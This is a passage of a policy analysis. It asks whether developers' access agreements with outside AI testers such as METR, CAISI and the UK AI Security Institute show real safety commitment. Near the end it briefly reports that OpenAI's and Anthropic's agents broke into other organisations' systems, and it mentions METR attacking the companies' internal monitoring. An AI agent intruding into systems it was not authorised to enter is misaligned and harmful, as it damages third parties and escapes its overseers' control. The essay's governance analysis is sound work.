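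The gaps are also hard to interpret. CAISI may have tested several unreleased models from Microsoft and xAI and kept the results private. Mistral might have arranged tests that neither METR nor NIST had any reason to list.

### What METR's list counts

METR is the only independent evaluator with a long public list covering several developers, so it is tempting to use the list as a league table. Its 15 entries up to November 2026 divide as follows:

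| Developer | With the company as partner | Without company involvement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | 7 | 0 |
| Anthropic alone | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic in one report | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, once together with Qwen | 0 | 3 |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Mistral | 0 | 0 |

The number of entries for each developer depends on more than its openness. OpenAI appears in nine and Anthropic in five, but a company that launches models more often gives METR more occasions to write a report. METR is also small and has little reason to spend weeks on a model well behind the leaders.

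METR's changing priorities have also affected the count. The list has one entry for 2023, three for 2024 and nine for 2025, but only two for 2026. Developers were giving METR more access that year, but it spent much of its time on the Frontier Risk Report, on reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and on attacking both companies' internal monitoring, none of which counts as a model evaluation on this list.

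The zeros in the bottom row are just as unreliable. Google and Meta each let METR test an internal model for the Frontier Risk Report. xAI has given METR access and tokens, though METR has published no evaluation of an xAI model on the list.

The dates are more informative. Seven of the 12 partnership entries are dated the day the developer launched or previewed the model, so METR must have had access to those models earlier. Six of the seven concern OpenAI. METR's first two reports that covered only Anthropic models came out weeks or months after launch, and its report on Opus 5.5 was the first such report to come out on launch day. A late report doesn't rule out early access, though, because METR may have taken longer to write it.

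### Two attempts to score developers

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. On each indicator, they gave a company a 1 if they found enough evidence in its own publications and a 0 if they did not. They ignored leaks, press reports and other people's analysis.

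The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher.

The gap in scores between the leaders and the rest may have little to do with commitment. The leaders have more staff to write safety documents, and some of the lower scorers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, do not mainly develop frontier models. A company can also score 0 on a measure just because it disclosed nothing. Eleven of the 16 scored 0 on protecting their models' weights, but a company with good defences might reasonably decline to describe them.

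The overall score is a particularly poor guide to outside testing, because only one indicator in 30 concerns it directly. A company that stopped all external testing would lose 3.3 percentage points. The indicator is either met or not met, so a week's access to a checkpoint counts the same as six months' access to the finished model. The researchers acknowledge that yes-or-no scoring leaves out valuable information.

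Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the promises in 12 developers' safety frameworks, not the developers' conduct. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a developer identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who is in charge. They gave supporting quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement for each score, so a developer can see exactly where it disagrees.

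Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the researchers measured a young industry against old ones. But the researchers also calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where copying the best would bring a score of 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors.

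The researchers judged only whether a framework contained a promise, not whether the promise was good or the developer kept it. Their benchmark also came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, so other specialists might have chosen different criteria.

OpenAI ranks first in one study and Anthropic in the other because the studies scored different things. The first gave credit for published evidence of what a company had done by 2024, and the second for detailed commitments in a single document. Which company appears more committed therefore depends on the study chosen. Neither study measured what a developer gave up, so neither shows whether a developer sent a costly signal.

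### Why refusing became less attractive

The benefits of signing explain most of the spread of access agreements, so their spread is weak evidence that developers have all become more committed.

The most obvious benefit of granting access is expert help, as CAISI's discovery of the ChatGPT Agent flaws showed. OpenAI told the Trump administration in August 2026 that it wanted the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of any cybersecurity testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). If officials are going to examine a company's models anyway, the company has good reason to prefer examiners who understand the models.

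The prospect of selling to the government may matter more. Three days after signing the June executive order, President Trump issued a memorandum that told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The Congressional Research Service treats the two documents as related. The memorandum doesn't make testing a condition of a contract, but a developer that hopes to sell to those agencies would find it awkward to refuse to let them test its models.

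Signing also helped companies prepare for stricter government oversight, and perhaps prevent it. According to Tom's Hardware, the agreements of May 2026 came one day after reports that the administration was considering a compulsory review of models before release. The companies must have been negotiating before the reports, though they may have known what officials were considering. The June executive order set up a voluntary framework, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, said this could become a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight". It advised developers to consider leaving time in their release schedules for up to 30 days of government access.

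The order also reduced the drawbacks of taking part. Under the White House text, the government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, computer security, insider risk and intellectual property. Participants may still face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and the Congressional Research Service warns that a federal collection of sensitive model details could itself attract attackers.

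By August the administration was apparently asking for more than occasional cooperation. Developers of closed models agreed at a White House meeting to give the government access 30 days before release, according to *Белый дом договорился с IT-гигантами о проверках ИИ-моделей*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The period in the order is "up to" 30 days, and outsiders can't check which version the companies accepted because the government has kept the framework confidential.

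Anthropic's experience shows that working with government testers does not guarantee the government's goodwill. The company had worked with them since 2024, but in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk after it refused to relax its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Trump and the defense secretary set out a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government. The refusal is better evidence of what Anthropic will give up for a principle than its agreement with CAISI, because four competitors have such agreements too. But the refusal concerned how customers may use a model, and a company could hold firm on that and still launch a model too early.

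### What is no longer voluntary

As more places pass laws on frontier AI, granting access will in some cases show only that a developer obeys the law. So far the laws mostly require developers to explain their testing, and few require them to give external testers access.

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them, but doesn't require outside evaluators. Signatories to the code of practice published in July 2025 promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed, or unless they searched early and found nobody suitable. Signing is optional, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must also give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,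 Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promise about evaluators, and Meta refused to sign.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they launch a new frontier model, to state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that invited no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

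The California law makes some voluntary promises riskier to break, because its fines of up to $1 million per violation also apply when a developer breaks its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it is legally unclear what counts as a breach. If a framework said that outsiders would test every new model, skipping a test could bring a fine, which is a small tied-hands cost. In the earlier example, a week's delay cost $46 million, so a developer that skipped the test could pay the maximum fine for one violation and still save $45 million. The fine may have more effect on how developers word their frameworks, since a framework that says they "may consider" outside tests is very hard to violate.

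No federal law requires evaluation before deployment. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require it for certain models, and suggests that Congress consider whether to keep relying on voluntary participation. CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing when the May agreements were signed.

The White House accord of September 2026 comes with dates but no legal force. On 3 December officials met its signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House said they had agreed:

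| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

An external auditor need not test unreleased models. The published steps don't specify what the auditor may see, whether it must work before launches or who will read its conclusions. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance either, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn told the agency that the role of government testing was unclear if companies were also being encouraged to hire their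 own evaluators. A developer could respond to a request for deeper CAISI access by saying that it already has an auditor.

### The model that British testers didn't get

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It had never bypassed the institute before, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. If access shows commitment, this was a bad sign, because a company known for inviting testers had left out one of the most capable institutes in the world for a model line known for its hacking ability.

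Two weeks later a different explanation emerged. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

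The policy as described required American testers to go first but did not forbid British tests. That would explain how AISI had been able to test a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, if American testers had it earlier. But this order can amount to a ban when a launch is close. If the Americans take 30 days and the developer launches on day 31, AISI gets no time to test before release.

The request may not explain the Mythos decision. Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the government to expand access abroad. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Yet Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before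 Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic could have told AISI that nobody abroad had the model without saying why. Anthropic also had a recent reason for caution, because in June the government had barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5.

The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the White House request to these models and described it as the second blow that month for AISI. METR published its evaluation of Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic, on launch day. Someone watching only AISI would have concluded that Anthropic was shutting testers out, even though it had given METR access.

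The earlier example shows why such an absence is uninformative. Access brought a benefit of $25 million. The committed Developer A admitted testers at a cost of $9 million, and Developer B refused because admitting them would have cost it $40 million. Suppose that sharing a model with a foreign institute would also cost either company $30 million in lost goodwill in Washington. A's cost rises to $39 million and B's to $70 million, so both refuse. Observers who don't know about the extra $30 million would wrongly conclude that A had become more like B.

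In October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and American developers could again give AISI models before release, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it was unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He was cautious about how long the access would last, saying that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

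Some developers are also absent from Washington's own programme because it exempts models with publicly available weights, including those from Chinese developers, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Participation therefore can't indicate whether a company such as Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 in July, is committed. Anthropic's chief executive had wanted compulsory government reviews for both open and closed models. These would have protected the public from untested models of both kinds, and also subjected Anthropic's cheaper competitors to the delays it faces.

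### How much the differences reveal

Signing a CAISI agreement no longer shows which of the five signatories are more committed, because all of them have done it (a pooling outcome). If pooling were complete, no developer would have a reason to offer testers more than the others did. But METR's embedded team at Anthropic and OpenAI's four pilots both go well beyond what the companies' government agreements are known to require, which suggests that pooling is incomplete.

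Judging by public reports, Meta had done more to open its models to outside testing before it signed with CAISI than xAI, which signed in May. Meta took part in METR's published Frontier Risk Report months before it was ready to sign, and there is no comparable public report on an xAI model. Whether a company has signed may therefore be a poor way to tell developers apart, even though Meta, the main American company that hadn't signed, also refused to sign the European code.

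Which developers have signed also depends on the agreement. The White House accord includes Meta and Nvidia but not Microsoft, which has agreements with both CAISI and AISI. Chinese developers' lack of a CAISI agreement probably reflects the rivalry between the US and Chinese governments more than anything about the companies. Signing still separates some developers from others, but it isn't a reliable sign of how committed they are.

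Depth of access and publication rights divide the field much more finely. One measure of this, also used for the car ratings, is the chance that two developers picked at random fall into different groups. The table covers six American developers, and the groups based on depth are a rough judgement from public information up to November 2026.

| Basis for grouping | Groups | Chance that two differ |
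|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreement in June 2026 | Five with one; Meta without | 33% |
| CAISI agreement if Meta signs | All six with one | 0% |
| Depth and publication | Anthropic; OpenAI; Google and Meta; Microsoft and xAI | 87% |
| The same, counting Anthropic and OpenAI as alike | Three groups of two | 80% |

Google and Meta are in the same group because each gave METR an internal model for a single published exercise. Microsoft and xAI have agreements but no widely known published independent evaluation of similar depth. A private test could put either of them in a different group, which is one reason to treat the percentages as illustrative.

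Commitment is only one possible cause of these differences. METR decides where to spend its time, and it has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023. Those two companies also had the most damage to their reputations to repair in the autumn of 2026, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A developer under investigation gains more from a respected outsider's presence than one facing no scrutiny. Microsoft and Google sell many other products, so a reputation for careful AI may be worth less to them relative to their size.

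Letting testers publish without a veto is better evidence of a developer's motives than granting them access. Any developer would want the free advice that comes with access, but giving up the veto adds little to that advice. Even on publication rights, Anthropic and OpenAI differ only in degree, since both have kept some power to redact.

If all six signatories to the accord hire an external auditor by the end of December, having an auditor will no longer distinguish them from one another. Their contracts with the auditors might still distinguish them, if the companies publish those contracts. Readers could then see which auditors may examine a model before its launch, choose their own questions and tell the public when the company disagrees with them.
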